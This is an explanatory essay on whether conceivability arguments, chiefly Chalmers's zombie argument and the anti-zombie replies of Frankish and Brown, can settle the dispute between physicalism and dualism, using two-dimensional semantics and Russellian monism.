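# Can arguments from conceivability settle whether physicalism or dualism is true?

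## What physicalism and dualism claim, and what it is to conceive of something

A conceivability argument moves from what people can coherently suppose to a claim about what is possible, and often on to a claim about what the world contains. The best-known examples concern conscious experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee or feel a burn. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes argued that mind and body are distinct because the mind could exist without the body. Recent philosophers more often appeal to zombies. A zombie is a physical duplicate of a conscious being, in a physically identical world, that has no experience. These philosophers argue that because zombies are conceivable, consciousness is not physical. Richard Brown, Keith Frankish and a few other philosophers reply that the same reasoning refutes dualism when applied to purely physical beings who are conscious.

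### What God had left to do

Physicalism, often called materialism, is the view that the physical facts of our world guarantee, by metaphysical necessity, all its facts, including those about consciousness. Dualism is the view that consciousness is something in addition to the physical, so the physical facts alone do not guarantee it.

Physicalists accept that there are pains, kangaroos and economies, but they hold that the physical facts could not be as they are without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* entry explains this with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. A picture made of dots may be symmetrical or cluttered, yet it consists only of dots and gaps, and two pictures could not differ in symmetry unless their dots differed somewhere. Physicalists think experience is related to the physical world roughly as the picture's symmetry is related to its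 dots.

In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke (1980) approaches the dispute by asking what God would have to do to create heat and pain. To make heat, he suggests, God need only set molecules moving. The only further task is to create beings who feel that motion as heat, although it can seem that God must also turn the motion into heat. Pain seems different. After creating and stimulating C-fibres, the nerve fibres that philosophers use as a stock example of the physical side of pain, God still seems to have to let the creature feel the stimulation as pain. God could apparently have let it feel a tickle, or nothing at all. If so, the pain and the stimulation are two things, since one could exist without the other.

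Kripke's example covers one kind of nerve activity and one kind of sensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* entry extends it to everything. Suppose God has created the whole physical universe. Would he have to do anything more for there to be consciousness? Physicalists have to answer no. Dualists answer yes, and David Chalmers suggests in *The Conscious Mind* that God would have to add a law connecting physical facts with experiences. With that law in place, the right brain state would always come with the right experience.

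So a dualist can agree with a physicalist that in our world a physical duplicate of a conscious person would always be conscious, but they disagree about what kind of guarantee this is.

### Metaphysical possibility

Some things are impossible only because of the laws of nature. Chalmers's example is a cubic mile of uranium-235, which could not exist stably in our world, whereas a cubic mile of gold could, though nobody has ever assembled one. Had the laws been different, the uranium might have held together. Something is metaphysically possible if it could have been the case at all, even under different laws. Philosophers call a complete way things could have been a possible world, and Chalmers suggests thinking of it as a world that God could have created. God could have made a world with flying telephones but not one with male vixens, because a vixen is by definition female. Chalmers uses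 these examples to explain what he calls "logical" possibility. He argues that the logically possible worlds are the same as the metaphysically possible ones, which some philosophers dispute.

Physicalists need to claim that zombies are metaphysically impossible, because most dualists could accept the weaker claim that the laws of nature rule them out.

Physicalism need not itself be a necessary truth. Most of its defenders think it is true of our world but could have been false, so they can allow that some other possible world contains immaterial souls. They cannot allow a possible world that matches ours in every physical respect but lacks the pains and colour experiences that ours contains.

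### P, Q and T

Let P be the complete microphysical truth about our world. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, take P to cover the fundamental entities, properties and laws of physics, stated in the language of a completed physics. They stipulate that P excludes anything mental that turns out to be fundamental. Nobody could write P down, but the arguments do not require anyone to.

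Q is a positive truth about someone's experience, for instance that a certain woman has a toothache at noon. Here, a truth is positive if it stays true however much one adds to the world. If a ghost were added in another galaxy, the woman would still have a toothache, but "There are no ghosts" would become false, so it is a negative truth.

The clause T, "and that is all there is", is needed because of negative truths. A world could contain every particle that ours does, in the same places, and also some angels, or some ectoplasm that affects nothing. So if our world has no angels, P does not guarantee the truth that there are no angels. Without T, physicalism would be false merely because a world like ours with angels added is possible. Chalmers and Jackson define T as the statement that our world is a minimal P-world, meaning a world where P holds that outstrips no other world where P holds.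 One world outstrips another if it contains a duplicate of the other as a proper part, but not vice versa. A world with angels outstrips the same world without them, so it is not minimal, and P and T together exclude angels.

Physicalists can now state their commitment in either of two ways:

- Necessarily, if P and T are true, then so is every other truth about our world.
- Necessarily, if P is true, then so is every positive truth about our world, including Q.

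In at least one strange case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience Physicalism* supplement describes, one version is true and the other false. Suppose that physical facts guarantee pain unless some non-physical "blocker" is present. A minimal physical duplicate of our world contains no blockers, so it contains pain, and the version with T holds. A duplicate with blockers added contains no pain, so the version about positive truths fails. How best to handle blockers is an open question. Outside such cases, a dualist who thinks that P could hold without Q rejects both versions.

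Anyone who asserts both P and T about our world has already sided with the physicalist. Suppose dualists are right, and a world could have all our physics and no experience. Our world would then outstrip that world, because it would contain a duplicate of it plus the experiences, and T would be false. Anyone can still suppose that P and T are both true and ask what follows, and the argument against dualism depends on such a supposition.

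Physicalism may also require more than that P necessitates Q. Howell (2015), in *The Physicalist's Tight Squeeze*, considers the idea that P might necessitate Q with no further explanation, and with nothing in the nature of either to connect them. He agrees with philosophers who refuse to call this physicalism, because ghosts and souls would pass the same test if physical facts happened to necessitate them too. This difficulty does not affect an argument against physicalism, since a single possible zombie world would show that P does not necessitate Q. It matters more to anyone who wants to infer physicalism from the claim that P necessitates Q.

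### What reasoning alone can show

Conceivability concerns a different connection between P and Q, which has to do with knowledge. Someone knows a truth a priori when their justification for it does not depend on experience. For example, we can know a priori that all philosophers are philosophers, but knowing that there is a table in this room requires experience, such as seeing it.

A set of facts often guarantees a further fact and also lets a reasoner deduce it. In Howell's example, nobody can infer that Alaska is the largest American state from the fact that Rhode Island is the smallest. But the areas of all the states in square centimetres guarantee that Alaska is the largest, and anyone with enough patience can deduce this from them.

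Kripke persuaded many philosophers that a truth can be necessary even if reasoning without experience could not reveal it. Chemists had to discover by experiment that water is H2O, so this truth is not a priori. But if water is H2O, then there is no possible world in which water exists and H2O does not, so the truth is necessary.

We can therefore ask whether P necessitates Q, and whether someone could deduce Q from P a priori. All physicalists say that P necessitates Q, but they disagree about whether Q could be deduced this way. The deduction need not be feasible for humans. Howell asks what a godlike reasoner could deduce, just as a mathematician can ask whether a theorem follows from the axioms of arithmetic even if the proof is too long for anyone to follow.

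### Two distinctions among kinds of conceivability

Roughly, a hypothesis is conceivable if it is coherent, meaning that a priori reasoning cannot rule it out. In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, Chalmers refines this definition with two distinctions that later writers on both sides have used.

Conceivability can be prima facie or ideal, depending on how good the reasoning is. A hypothesis is prima facie conceivable for a person who cannot rule it out a priori on first reflection, and ideally conceivable if even perfect a priori reasoning would not rule it out. For example, a village barber who is himself a villager, and who shaves all the villagers who do not shave themselves and nobody else, sounds possible at first. But if he shaves himself, he shaves someone he is not supposed to shave, and if he does not, he leaves out someone he is supposed to shave. The description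 contradicts itself, so the barber is at most prima facie conceivable.

Mathematics also has many hypotheses that are prima facie conceivable but not ideally conceivable. One is that pi, the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, equals one whole number divided by another. A person can understand circles, diameters and fractions and see nothing wrong with this hypothesis. But mathematicians proved in the eighteenth century that it is false, so it is neither ideally conceivable nor possible. A flying pig is prima facie conceivable and almost certainly ideally conceivable too, since no amount of reasoning seems likely to reveal a contradiction in it.

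The other distinction is between negative and positive conceivability. A hypothesis is negatively conceivable if a priori reasoning does not rule it out. It is positively conceivable if someone can coherently imagine a situation in which it is true, and can keep filling in the details without running into a contradiction. The flying pig is positively conceivable, because one can picture the wings and the take-off, and the picture is clearly of a pig that flies. A pupil who has never met the proof that pi is irrational may fail to rule out that pi is a fraction, but cannot imagine a situation in which it is one. The pupil could picture a professor announcing the numerator and denominator, but that is only a situation in which a professor makes a claim, which could be false.

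Whatever is positively conceivable is also negatively conceivable, because reasoning that ruled out a hypothesis would show that the imagined situation was incoherent. The converse is less obvious. Chalmers has argued that the two coincide for a perfect reasoner, but he grants that this is not obvious and usually frames his argument so that it works with either kind of conceivability.

Much of the dispute is about how demanding the standard of conceivability should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of zombies considers a very lenient standard, which requires only that a person could master the concept of pain without the concept of C-fibre stimulation, and vice versa. Almost everyone will grant that zombies are conceivable in that sense. But by the same standard it is conceivable that pi is a fraction, so this kind of conceivability cannot guarantee possibility. For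 this reason Chalmers rests his case on ideal conceivability. The negative version of his claim about zombies is that no a priori reasoning, however good, would rule out P being true and Q false. The positive version is the stronger claim that someone could, in principle, coherently imagine such a situation in full.

In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, Chalmers (2002) sorts physicalists by how they respond to the zombie argument. A type-A physicalist denies that zombies are conceivable, at least on reflection. A type-B physicalist grants that zombies are conceivable but denies that they are possible, often comparing the case with water and H2O. A type-C physicalist says that zombies seem conceivable now but would not if we knew or reasoned more.

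### What it would take to settle the matter

In the strictest sense, settling whether physicalism or dualism is true means proving one of them. A proof needs a valid argument, one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are, and premises established well enough to leave no serious doubt. Chalmers sets out the zombie argument in this form, with numbered premises leading to the conclusion that physicalism is false unless one unusual version of it is true.

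An argument can fall short of proof and still be evidence. Someone who is 80 per cent confident in each of two premises must, to be consistent, be at least 60 per cent confident in whatever follows from them, which may be much more confident than they were before. Kripke claims roughly this level of support for his own argument. He writes that his considerations "tell heavily against the usual forms of materialism", but adds that he has not proved that physicalists have no reply.

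At its weakest, a conceivability argument might only shift the burden of proof, so that one side has to give an explanation and the other can wait for it. Kripke also argues that anyone who identifies pain with a brain state has to explain away the impression that either could exist without the other. Similarly, Chalmers argues that because the zombie hypothesis looks coherent, its critics have to find the hidden incoherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead asks those who say zombies are conceivable to justify the claim, because the nature of experience is hard to understand and what strikes some people as obviously possible may conceal a contradiction. Neither allocation of the burden makes physicalism or dualism more likely by itself, since a side can be right even if it hasn't yet found the explanation it owes.

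## From an imagined unconscious duplicate to the falsity of physicalism

Chalmers aims to do more than shift the burden of proof. He argues that physicalism is false, and the simplest form of his argument is short:

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, then it is metaphysically possible.
3. If it is metaphysically possible, then physicalism is false.
4. Therefore, physicalism is false.

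If Q is the truth that someone is conscious, then a world where P is true and Q is false is a zombie world.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Descartes came close to the idea of a zombie, but he thought that a human body without a mind would soon give itself away because it could not use language creatively or cope with unfamiliar situations. The idea became easier to take seriously in the nineteenth century, when scientists began to think that every physical event, including human behaviour, might have a physical explanation. In 1931 G. F. Stout described a world in which human bodies speak in Parliament and argue about materialism although nobody has ever had an experience. He found this incredible, and used it against philosophers who held that experiences have no effects. Robert Kirk used zombies to argue against physicalism in 1974, though he later argued that they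 are not conceivable after all. Kripke's argument about pain and C-fibres, from the same decade, similarly infers what is possible from what we can conceive. Chalmers made the most systematic use of zombies in *The Conscious Mind* in 1996.

Premise 3 follows from what physicalists claim, as long as Q is a positive truth or we add T to P. The premise also requires Q to be true. If nobody had ever been conscious, a world with our physics and no consciousness would be our own world, and its possibility wouldn't count against physicalism. The version of the argument in *The Conscious Mind*, quoted in *Describing zombies*, begins by stating that our world contains conscious experiences. In the later version, Chalmers leaves this unstated and treats it as part of the case for premise 3.

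### Why zombies seem conceivable

Chalmers supports premise 1 with more than the apparent coherence of zombies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another of his arguments, in which tiny people shut down your brain and take over its work. Each does the job of one neuron, sending and receiving signals by mobile phone, while the rest of your body carries on as before. Some philosophers think this system would be conscious, but Chalmers needs only the claim that the question is open, because then it is conceivable that the system has no experience. A zombie differs from this system mainly in having neurons instead of tiny people, and it is hard to see why that difference should make the absence of experience inconceivable.

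The example will not persuade philosophers who think that being conscious just means having states that play the right role in thought and behaviour. They will say that the system is conscious by definition, and that a supposed zombie would be too. Chalmers thinks that such a functional account of consciousness offers the only remotely tenable way to deduce Q from P. Physics describes how things are arranged and how they change, so someone reasoning from P would need an account of experience in those terms, and he thinks that only a functional account could provide one. But he rejects functional accounts as mistaken about what "conscious" means. If he is right, even a perfect reasoner could not deduce Q from P.

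The argument does not need zombies. It needs only the possibility that a physical duplicate of someone could briefly have a slightly different experience, perhaps a different shade at one point in the background of the visual field. This case avoids objections about the strangeness of creatures that sincerely discuss feelings they do not have. In *Materialism and the Metaphysics of Modality*, Chalmers gives the example of Sydney Shoemaker, who denies that zombies are conceivable but accepts that two physical duplicates could conceivably see colours differently. Chalmers thinks this concession is enough for his argument.

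### Water that is not H2O

Premise 2 is more controversial, and many philosophers think the case of water refutes it. Since "water is H2O" is necessary but not a priori, the hypothesis that water is not H2O is conceivable, even on ideal reflection, but impossible. A type-B physicalist can say that zombies are likewise conceivable but impossible.

Chalmers replies by asking what we imagine when we imagine that water is not H2O. We might imagine a planet whose oceans and lakes contain a clear, drinkable liquid with a different chemical composition, which philosophers call XYZ. Such a planet seems possible, but the right way to describe it depends on how we think about it.

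We can take the XYZ world as actual by supposing that our own lakes have always contained XYZ and that the chemists made a mistake. On that supposition, we should conclude that water is XYZ, not H2O.

We can also take the XYZ world as counterfactual. We then hold fixed that our lakes really contain H2O, and ask how things would have been if they had contained XYZ. Kripke answers that they would have contained something that looked and tasted like water but was not water.

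A term's primary intension is what it picks out in a world taken as actual, and its secondary intension is what it picks out in a world taken as counterfactual. For "water" they come apart:

| | Our world | XYZ world |
|---|---|---|
| Primary intension of "water" | H2O | XYZ |
| Secondary intension of "water" | H2O | H2O, if there is any |
| "Water is not H2O", by primary intension | False | True |
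| "Water is not H2O", by secondary intension | False | False |

"Water is not H2O" is therefore 1-possible, because its primary intension is true in the XYZ world, but not 2-possible, because its secondary intension is true in no world.

To take a world as actual, we also have to suppose that we are somewhere in it, because "water" applies to the liquid around the speaker. If a planet had H2O lakes in the north and XYZ lakes in the south, we would need to know where we lived to decide what water was. Chalmers therefore uses "centred" worlds, in which one person is marked as the speaker and one time as the present.

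The same treatment works for Kripke's other examples. Hesperus and Phosphorus, the ancient names for the evening star and the morning star, both refer to Venus, so Hesperus could not have been anything other than Phosphorus. But there are possible worlds in which the bright objects in the evening and morning skies are two different bodies. If we learned that we lived in such a world, we should conclude that Hesperus is not Phosphorus.

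These examples refute the claim that whatever is conceivable is 2-possible, but not the claim that it is 1-possible, since in each example some possible world fits what we imagined. Chalmers therefore restates the link between conceivability and possibility as CP: whatever is ideally conceivable, taken as a hypothesis about the actual world, is 1-possible. The word "ideally" excludes mathematical mistakes, such as supposing that pi is a fraction, and the restriction to 1-possibility avoids counterexamples like the one about water.

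He could have kept premise 2 unchanged by using "conceivable" more strictly. In a strict sense, nobody who knows that water is H2O can conceive of water without H2O, only of something that resembles water. Conceivability in that sense may well guarantee 2-possibility, but what is conceivable would then depend on what scientists have discovered. A physicalist could say that experiences are brain processes and that zombies are therefore inconceivable, and no a priori argument could show otherwise.

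### Two versions of CP

Chalmers distinguishes a positive version of CP from a negative one:

- **CP+:** If a statement is ideally positively conceivable, it is 1-possible.
- **CP−:** If a statement is ideally negatively conceivable, it is 1-possible.

Anyone who accepts CP− has to accept CP+ as well, because everything positively conceivable is also negatively conceivable. CP− may be stronger than CP+, because there may be statements that nobody could rule out a priori but nobody could coherently imagine to be true.

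Mathematics might provide some. If even a perfect reasoner could not know a certain mathematical truth, nobody could rule out its negation. Yet the negation would be false in every possible world, so CP− would be false. Chalmers doubts that there are such truths, although he counts the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, among the more serious challenges. Such a truth would not refute CP+, since nobody can imagine a situation in which its negation holds.

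Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker raise a similar problem about everyday facts. They suggest that nobody could deduce from P alone that water boils at 100 degrees. If so, it is negatively conceivable that P is true and water does not boil at 100 degrees, though hardly anyone thinks this is possible. Chalmers and Jackson argue that a reasoner could deduce the boiling point from P together with the facts about experience, the clause T and information about the reasoner's place in the world. Chalmers adds that even if they are wrong, nobody can positively conceive of "water-zombies" in the way people can positively conceive of zombies. This objection therefore does not refute CP+ either.

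The zombie argument works with either version, as long as premise 1 uses the same kind of conceivability. Chalmers finds it very plausible that zombies are conceivable in both ways, so he prefers CP+, which has fewer potential counterexamples.

### From 1-possible to 2-possible

CP shows at most that zombies are 1-possible, and physicalists need to deny only that they are 2-possible. Physicalists say that our physical facts could not have obtained without our experiences, which is a claim about worlds taken as counterfactual. A physicalist could therefore accept that "P is true and Q is false" is true in some world taken as actual, but reply that this world is like the XYZ world. The first world might contain things that behave just like our particles but are made of something else. In that case, it would not show that our physics can exist without consciousness, just as the XYZ world does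 not show that water can exist without H2O.

This reply fails if P's primary intension is the same as its secondary intension, and likewise for Q. In that case, a world that makes "P is true and Q is false" true when we take it as actual also makes it true when we take it as counterfactual. *A Conceivability Argument* lists the two requirements as separate premises, one about the word "pain" and one about every fundamental physical concept. Chalmers thinks the requirement is plausible for words about experience but doubtful for words of physics.

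His reason in the case of experience comes from Kripke. Something other than moving molecules could cause the sensation of heat, so something could feel like heat without being heat. But it is hard to see how something could feel just like consciousness without being consciousness, so there seems to be no "pseudoconsciousness" comparable to XYZ, the liquid that resembles water but isn't water. "Consciousness" therefore apparently picks out the same thing whether we consider a world as actual or as counterfactual.

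Chalmers used to say that his argument would work even without this assumption. Suppose "consciousness" had two intensions. There would still be a zombie world in which nothing fits the primary intension, whereas something in our world does. The two worlds would therefore differ in some respect that P does not settle, and physicalism would be false of that respect even if it were true of consciousness itself. In *Strong necessities and the mind–body problem*, Chalmers (2013) admits that this was "a little quick". Comparing primary and secondary intensions requires describing the worlds in a basic vocabulary whose words do not themselves change what they pick out. So either words for experiences are stable in this way, or truths about experience must follow a priori from truths in words that are. He finds this condition plausible, but it gives a physicalist who thinks our words for experience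 work differently a further premise to attack.

### Mass and the Russellian monist's way out

"Mass" seems more like "water". Physicists identify mass by what it does, such as making things resist acceleration and attract one another. So the primary intension of "mass" plausibly picks out, in each world, whatever property does these things. Suppose this property is M in our world. On the view that Chalmers finds most plausible, "mass" then refers to M in every counterfactual world. If another property did these things in another world, that world would contain "schmass" instead of mass.

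The schmass world would have the same structure as ours, and its physicists would write the same equations. It would differ only in the intrinsic nature of the things that fill the structure. P would be true in this world if we took it as actual, because P would then be about whatever plays the roles of mass, charge and spin there. But P would be false if we took the world as counterfactual, because it lacks the properties that play those roles in our world.

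Suppose, then, that every world with our structure and no consciousness is a schmass world. Zombies would be 1-possible but not 2-possible. This requires that the structure physics describes is not enough for consciousness, but that this structure together with the intrinsic nature of our physical properties is. This view is called Russellian monism, after Bertrand Russell. He held that perception reveals only the effects of physical properties and science only their relations, so we learn from neither what the properties are like in themselves. These intrinsic properties might be simple experiences, or they might be what Chalmers calls protophenomenal properties, which are not experiences but make up experiences when organised in the right way.

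Chalmers accepts that his argument cannot exclude this view, so he writes it into the conclusion:

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, then it is 1-possible.
3. If it is 1-possible, then it is 2-possible or Russellian monism is true.
4. If it is 2-possible, then physicalism is false.
5. Therefore, physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

The exception would be unnecessary if "mass" meant, in every world, whatever plays the role of mass. Schmass would then be mass, and P would have a single intension. Zombies would be 2-possible if they were 1-possible, and the argument would refute physicalism without exception. So the exception depends on a disputed view about physical terms. Chalmers grants this view to his opponents partly because he thinks it is correct.

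Whether Russellian monism is a kind of physicalism depends on whether the hidden intrinsic properties count as physical. If they do, physicalism can be true even though the zombie argument is sound. Many physicalists would not welcome this, since the fundamental properties of matter would then have a special connection with experience that is absent from physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Russellian monists also seem unable to explain why the intrinsic properties in our world give rise to consciousness when others that could play the same physical role would not. Philip Goff thinks Russellian monism weakens the zombie argument, and he recommends an argument from ghosts, which are subjects of experience with no physical nature.

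In his reply to Shoemaker and others, Chalmers calls Russellian monism perhaps his favourite position on the mind-body problem. In 2013 he wrote that he divided his confidence between it and the view that minds are separate substances.

### Strong necessities

A type-B physicalist who does not want to be a Russellian monist has to reject CP. To show what this involves, Chalmers distinguishes weak necessities from strong ones. "Water is H2O" is a weak necessity. It is true in every world taken as counterfactual, but false in the XYZ world taken as actual. A strong necessity would be true in every possible world taken either way, although nobody could know it a priori. The existence of an omniscient god would be an example if it were necessary but not knowable a priori, but the claim that such a god exists is at least as controversial as physicalism.

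The physicalist has to say that "If P, then Q" is a strong necessity. On Kripke's account, when we imagine that water is not H2O, we imagine a possible world and describe it wrongly. But according to the type-B physicalist, someone who imagines zombies can get every detail of the description right and still not be imagining a possible world. So physicalists cannot simply cite water as a precedent. Some accept this and say that consciousness is a unique case, often because of the special concepts we use to think about experience.

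Kallestrup (2006), in *Physicalism, conceivability and strong necessities*, thinks that physicalists do have a precedent, because the zombie argument itself relies on assumptions about meaning that give us reason to believe in strong necessities within microphysics. If so, some of Chalmers's complaints about strong necessities are unwarranted, and the others count equally against dualists. For example, suppose a description in quantum mechanics picks out H2O. It is necessary but not a priori that the substance it describes is H2O. If the terms on both sides each have a single intension, this truth holds in every world, whether we consider that world as actual or as counterfactual.

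Chalmers answers that the terms probably do not have a single intension, for the same reason that "mass" does not. He also points to worlds with different quantum laws, where something with the described structure has different chemical properties. If we lived in such a world, we should say that it is not H2O. This answer is consistent with his treatment of "mass", but it makes him rely more on the view of physical terms that lets Russellian monists escape his argument.

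### The rational roots of possibility

CP might have no clear counterexamples and still be false. Chalmers's main positive argument for it begins with what philosophers use possible worlds for, such as understanding reasoning about what would have happened and saying what people believe. Even if no world with different laws of nature were metaphysically possible, a physicist trying to discover the laws would still consider rival hypotheses and work out what would follow from each. To make sense of her reasoning, we need worlds, or something very like them, in which the rival laws hold.

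Even people who think zombies are impossible can follow a story about them and tell which sentences are true in it. Chalmers concludes that we need a space of "logically possible" worlds, including zombie worlds, with one for every ideally conceivable situation. Anyone who doubts that such worlds exist can construct them from complete descriptions that contain no a priori contradiction.

Chalmers then argues that we need no space of worlds beyond the logically possible ones. We get Kripke's results about water and Hesperus by evaluating sentences in these worlds in two ways, taking the worlds as actual or as counterfactual. Metaphysical necessity is just truth in all the logically possible worlds taken as counterfactual. A believer in strong necessities has to add a second, smaller space of worlds and accept as a further basic fact that zombie worlds fall outside it. Chalmers calls this "modal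 dualism" and says the second space "answers to no-one and does no work". It would also be hard to know anything about this space. If metaphysical possibility is independent of what we can conceive, he asks, why shouldn't there be just one metaphysically possible world, or 37?

A physicalist can reply that we do have a separate idea of how things really could have been, and that a story can be coherent without describing anything that could have happened. Chalmers doubts that we have this idea. People often talk about what is conceivable and about what the laws of nature allow, but he finds it very hard to give examples from outside philosophy of people talking about a kind of possibility in between. The physicist and the zombie story show that we need a space of coherent situations to understand thought and language, but not that each of those situations could have been real. To show that,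 Chalmers relies on the claim that a second space, containing only the situations that could have been real, would be superfluous. His opponents have no reason to accept this claim if they think the second space explains why zombies are impossible.

David Papineau goes further and argues that metaphysical possibility has nothing to do with conceivability. On Kripke's view, it is necessary that Papineau's father is Owen Papineau, but nobody could know this a priori, so facts about what is conceivable cannot explain why it is necessary. Chalmers replies that they can when combined with an ordinary fact. He thinks we know a priori that if a person has certain parents, that person could not have had others. Together with the fact that Owen is David's father, this implies that David could not have had a different father. He proposes that every necessity we cannot know a priori follows in this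 way from an ordinary fact and an a priori truth. He concedes that the idea of what would have been the case cannot be reduced to the idea of what we can know a priori, but he still needs only one space of worlds.

### The charge of brute necessity

Chalmers also objects that strong necessities would be brute, meaning nothing would explain them. A priori reasoning does not rule out zombie worlds. We can learn by observation which possible world is ours, but this cannot make the others impossible. The impossibility of zombies would therefore resemble a fundamental law of nature, which we also accept without explanation, except that such laws could presumably have been different. Chalmers adds that a type-B physicalist's theory of consciousness would look much like a dualist's. Both would contain basic principles connecting brain processes with experiences, which the physicalist would call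 identities or necessities and the dualist would call laws.

Joseph Levine replies that the physicalist can explain the necessity. Suppose that pain is a certain brain process. We know a priori that if two things are identical, they are necessarily identical, so the process could not occur without the pain. Chalmers answers that this only moves the problem, because now the identity itself has no explanation. Scientists can explain why water is H2O by connecting our idea of the familiar liquid with our idea of the chemical compound. Nobody seems able to give a similar explanation of why a brain process is pain. Some physicalists think that identities never need explaining, since there is no question of why a thing is itself. Chalmers thinks we still need to explain how two such different ideas can be ideas of the same thing.

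By 2013 Chalmers gives the charge of bruteness only a minor role and relies mainly on the argument against modal dualism, because he finds questions about possibility slightly less murky than questions about what needs explaining. A necessity could be real even if nothing explains it, and someone with strong independent reasons to believe that consciousness is physical may be willing to accept one. Chalmers allows that such reasons "count for something", but he thinks the physicalist must then give an independent account of the kind of possibility that zombies are supposed to lack.

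## The same reasoning turned against dualism

Physicalists usually answer the zombie argument by denying either that zombies are conceivable or that whatever is conceivable is possible. Frankish (2007), in *The anti-zombie argument*, instead uses the same form of argument, including CP, to argue for physicalism. Where Chalmers imagines removing our consciousness without changing our physical features, Frankish imagines removing any non-physical features we may have without changing our consciousness.

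An anti-zombie is a physical duplicate of one of us that has no non-physical properties but is conscious as we are. It lives in a world that duplicates ours physically and contains nothing non-physical. If physicalism is true, we are anti-zombies. Brown calls such a creature a "shombie" in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Dualism*, and he lists several other philosophers who have made similar arguments, including Balog.

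Frankish (2022), in *Zombies, duplicates, and theories*, distinguishes a "bare" physical duplicate from a "rich" one, which also has any properties that contingent laws of nature attach to the physical ones. A dualist who believes in laws connecting brains with experiences expects a rich duplicate of a conscious person to be conscious. An anti-zombie has to be bare, but it is easy to imagine a conscious rich duplicate instead.

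### Frankish's argument, premise by premise

The two arguments match line by line:

| | Zombie argument | Anti-zombie argument |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Zombies are conceivable. | Anti-zombies are conceivable. |
| Premise 2 | If zombies are conceivable, they are possible. | If anti-zombies are conceivable, they are possible. |
| Premise 3 | If zombies are possible, consciousness is not physical. | If anti-zombies are possible, consciousness is physical. |
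| Conclusion | Consciousness is not physical. | Consciousness is physical. |

Frankish supports premise 1 as Chalmers does, by pointing out that the description seems coherent. He also cites John Locke, who thought we could not rule out a priori that God might give matter the power to think. Brown adds that people have found the idea of a physical mind coherent since Democritus, and that anyone who tries to explain how consciousness could be physical must find it conceivable. This is good evidence that anti-zombies are prima facie conceivable, but both arguments need ideal conceivability, which does not follow. Mathematicians, for example, spent centuries trying to square the circle, which turned out to be impossible.

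Frankish also sketches in more detail how someone might imagine an anti-zombie. We have to imagine a creature with our physical structure whose thoughts about its experiences refer to physical states of its brain. If a thought refers to whatever has the right causal connection with it, and certain brain states cause the creature's thoughts about pain, then those thoughts refer to brain states, even though the creature does not think of them as brain states. Frankish admits that we do not know whether our own brains work this way, so we cannot be sure that the details are coherent. A dualist can reply that a zombie's thoughts might refer to its brain states in the same way, so the story does not yet include any experience.

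Premise 2 is an application of CP, so anyone who relies on CP in the zombie argument has to accept it here too.

Premise 3 takes several steps:

1. In the anti-zombie world, consciousness is physical, so the microphysical facts of that world necessitate it.
2. Every possible world with the same microphysical facts therefore contains the same consciousness.
3. Our world has the same microphysical facts, because the anti-zombie world is a physical duplicate of ours.
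4. So the microphysical facts of our world necessitate our consciousness.

Physicalism may require more than this because, as Howell pointed out, physical facts might necessitate something non-physical. Frankish replies that this could happen only if laws connecting the physical with the non-physical held in every possible world. A defender of the zombie argument cannot accept such laws, because we can conceive of them failing, so CP implies that they could fail.

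The argument has another gap, because we might have two matching sets of experiences, one physical and one non-physical. Our physics would then guarantee consciousness, but physicalism would be false because of the second set. Frankish doubts that this is coherent and says that simplicity counts overwhelmingly against it. He is probably right, but simplicity is a reason for preferring one theory to another, and CP cannot supply that reason. So the last step to physicalism already depends on something other than conceivability.

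If the argument is sound, it shows only that consciousness is physical in our world. Other possible worlds could still contain conscious souls, or creatures whose consciousness depends on quite different physical states.

### Brown's two-dimensional version

Brown attacks dualism more directly. He thinks a dualist must hold that, necessarily, if Q is true, then P and T are not both true. In other words, any world with our experiences must contain something besides our physics. One possible world where P, T and Q are all true would refute this claim, and Brown argues that there is one:

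1. It is conceivable that P, T and Q are all true.
2. If this is conceivable, then it is 1-possible.
3. If it is 1-possible, then it is 2-possible.
4. If it is 2-possible, then dualism is false.
5. Therefore, dualism is false.

Brown means ideal negative conceivability, so we can conceive that consciousness is physical without explaining how it could be. Brown compares this with conceiving that there is an unknowable truth, which we can do without knowing what that truth is.

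This makes premise 1 easier to defend but premise 2 harder, because premise 2 now depends on CP−, the version of CP that faces more potential counterexamples. Chalmers can run the zombie argument with CP+, so a dualist who accepts only CP+ can reject Brown's premise 2 and keep the zombie argument. To answer this dualist, Brown would have to show that anti-zombies are positively conceivable. He thinks a case for this can be made but does not make it.

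Brown also seems to attribute to dualists the very strong claim that every world with our physics and nothing else lacks our experiences. Feng (2017), in *Conceivability and Possibility*, defines dualism as the claim that P and T could be true without Q, which requires only one world with our physics, nothing else and no experience. But the two claims are equivalent if all worlds with our physics and nothing else are alike.

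### Why zombies and anti-zombies cannot both be possible

The same fact about these worlds puts the two arguments in conflict. Suppose that one possible world contains our physics, nothing else and no experience, while another contains our physics, nothing else and our experiences. We can derive a contradiction:

1. The two worlds are physical duplicates.
2. The second world contains experiences and the first does not, so the second contains something that the first lacks.
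3. The first world contains only physics, so the second world contains a duplicate of the first and something more. In Chalmers and Jackson's terms, it outstrips the first.
4. T is true in the second world, so it outstrips no world where P is true.
5. P is true in the first world, so the second world both outstrips it and does not.

In Frankish's shorter version, only one possible world is a bare physical duplicate of ours. Its inhabitants are either conscious, which makes them anti-zombies, or not conscious, which makes them zombies.

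Some versions of the zombie argument omit T, so their zombie worlds could contain something extra, such as ectoplasm that affects nothing. Removing the ectoplasm would leave a world that contains only our physics. If anyone in that world had a toothache, someone in the world with ectoplasm would have one too, because adding ectoplasm would not remove the pain. But nobody in a zombie world feels pain, so the purely physical world is also a zombie world.

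The one exception involves blockers, imagined non-physical things that stop physical facts from guaranteeing pain. If blockers are possible, there could be a zombie world with them and an anti-zombie world without them. The exception disappears if zombies must also be bare duplicates, as Frankish (2005) first defined them in *The anti-zombie argument for physicalism*. *The Conceivability Wars* (Cortesi, 2026) also includes the clause "and nothing else" in both arguments.

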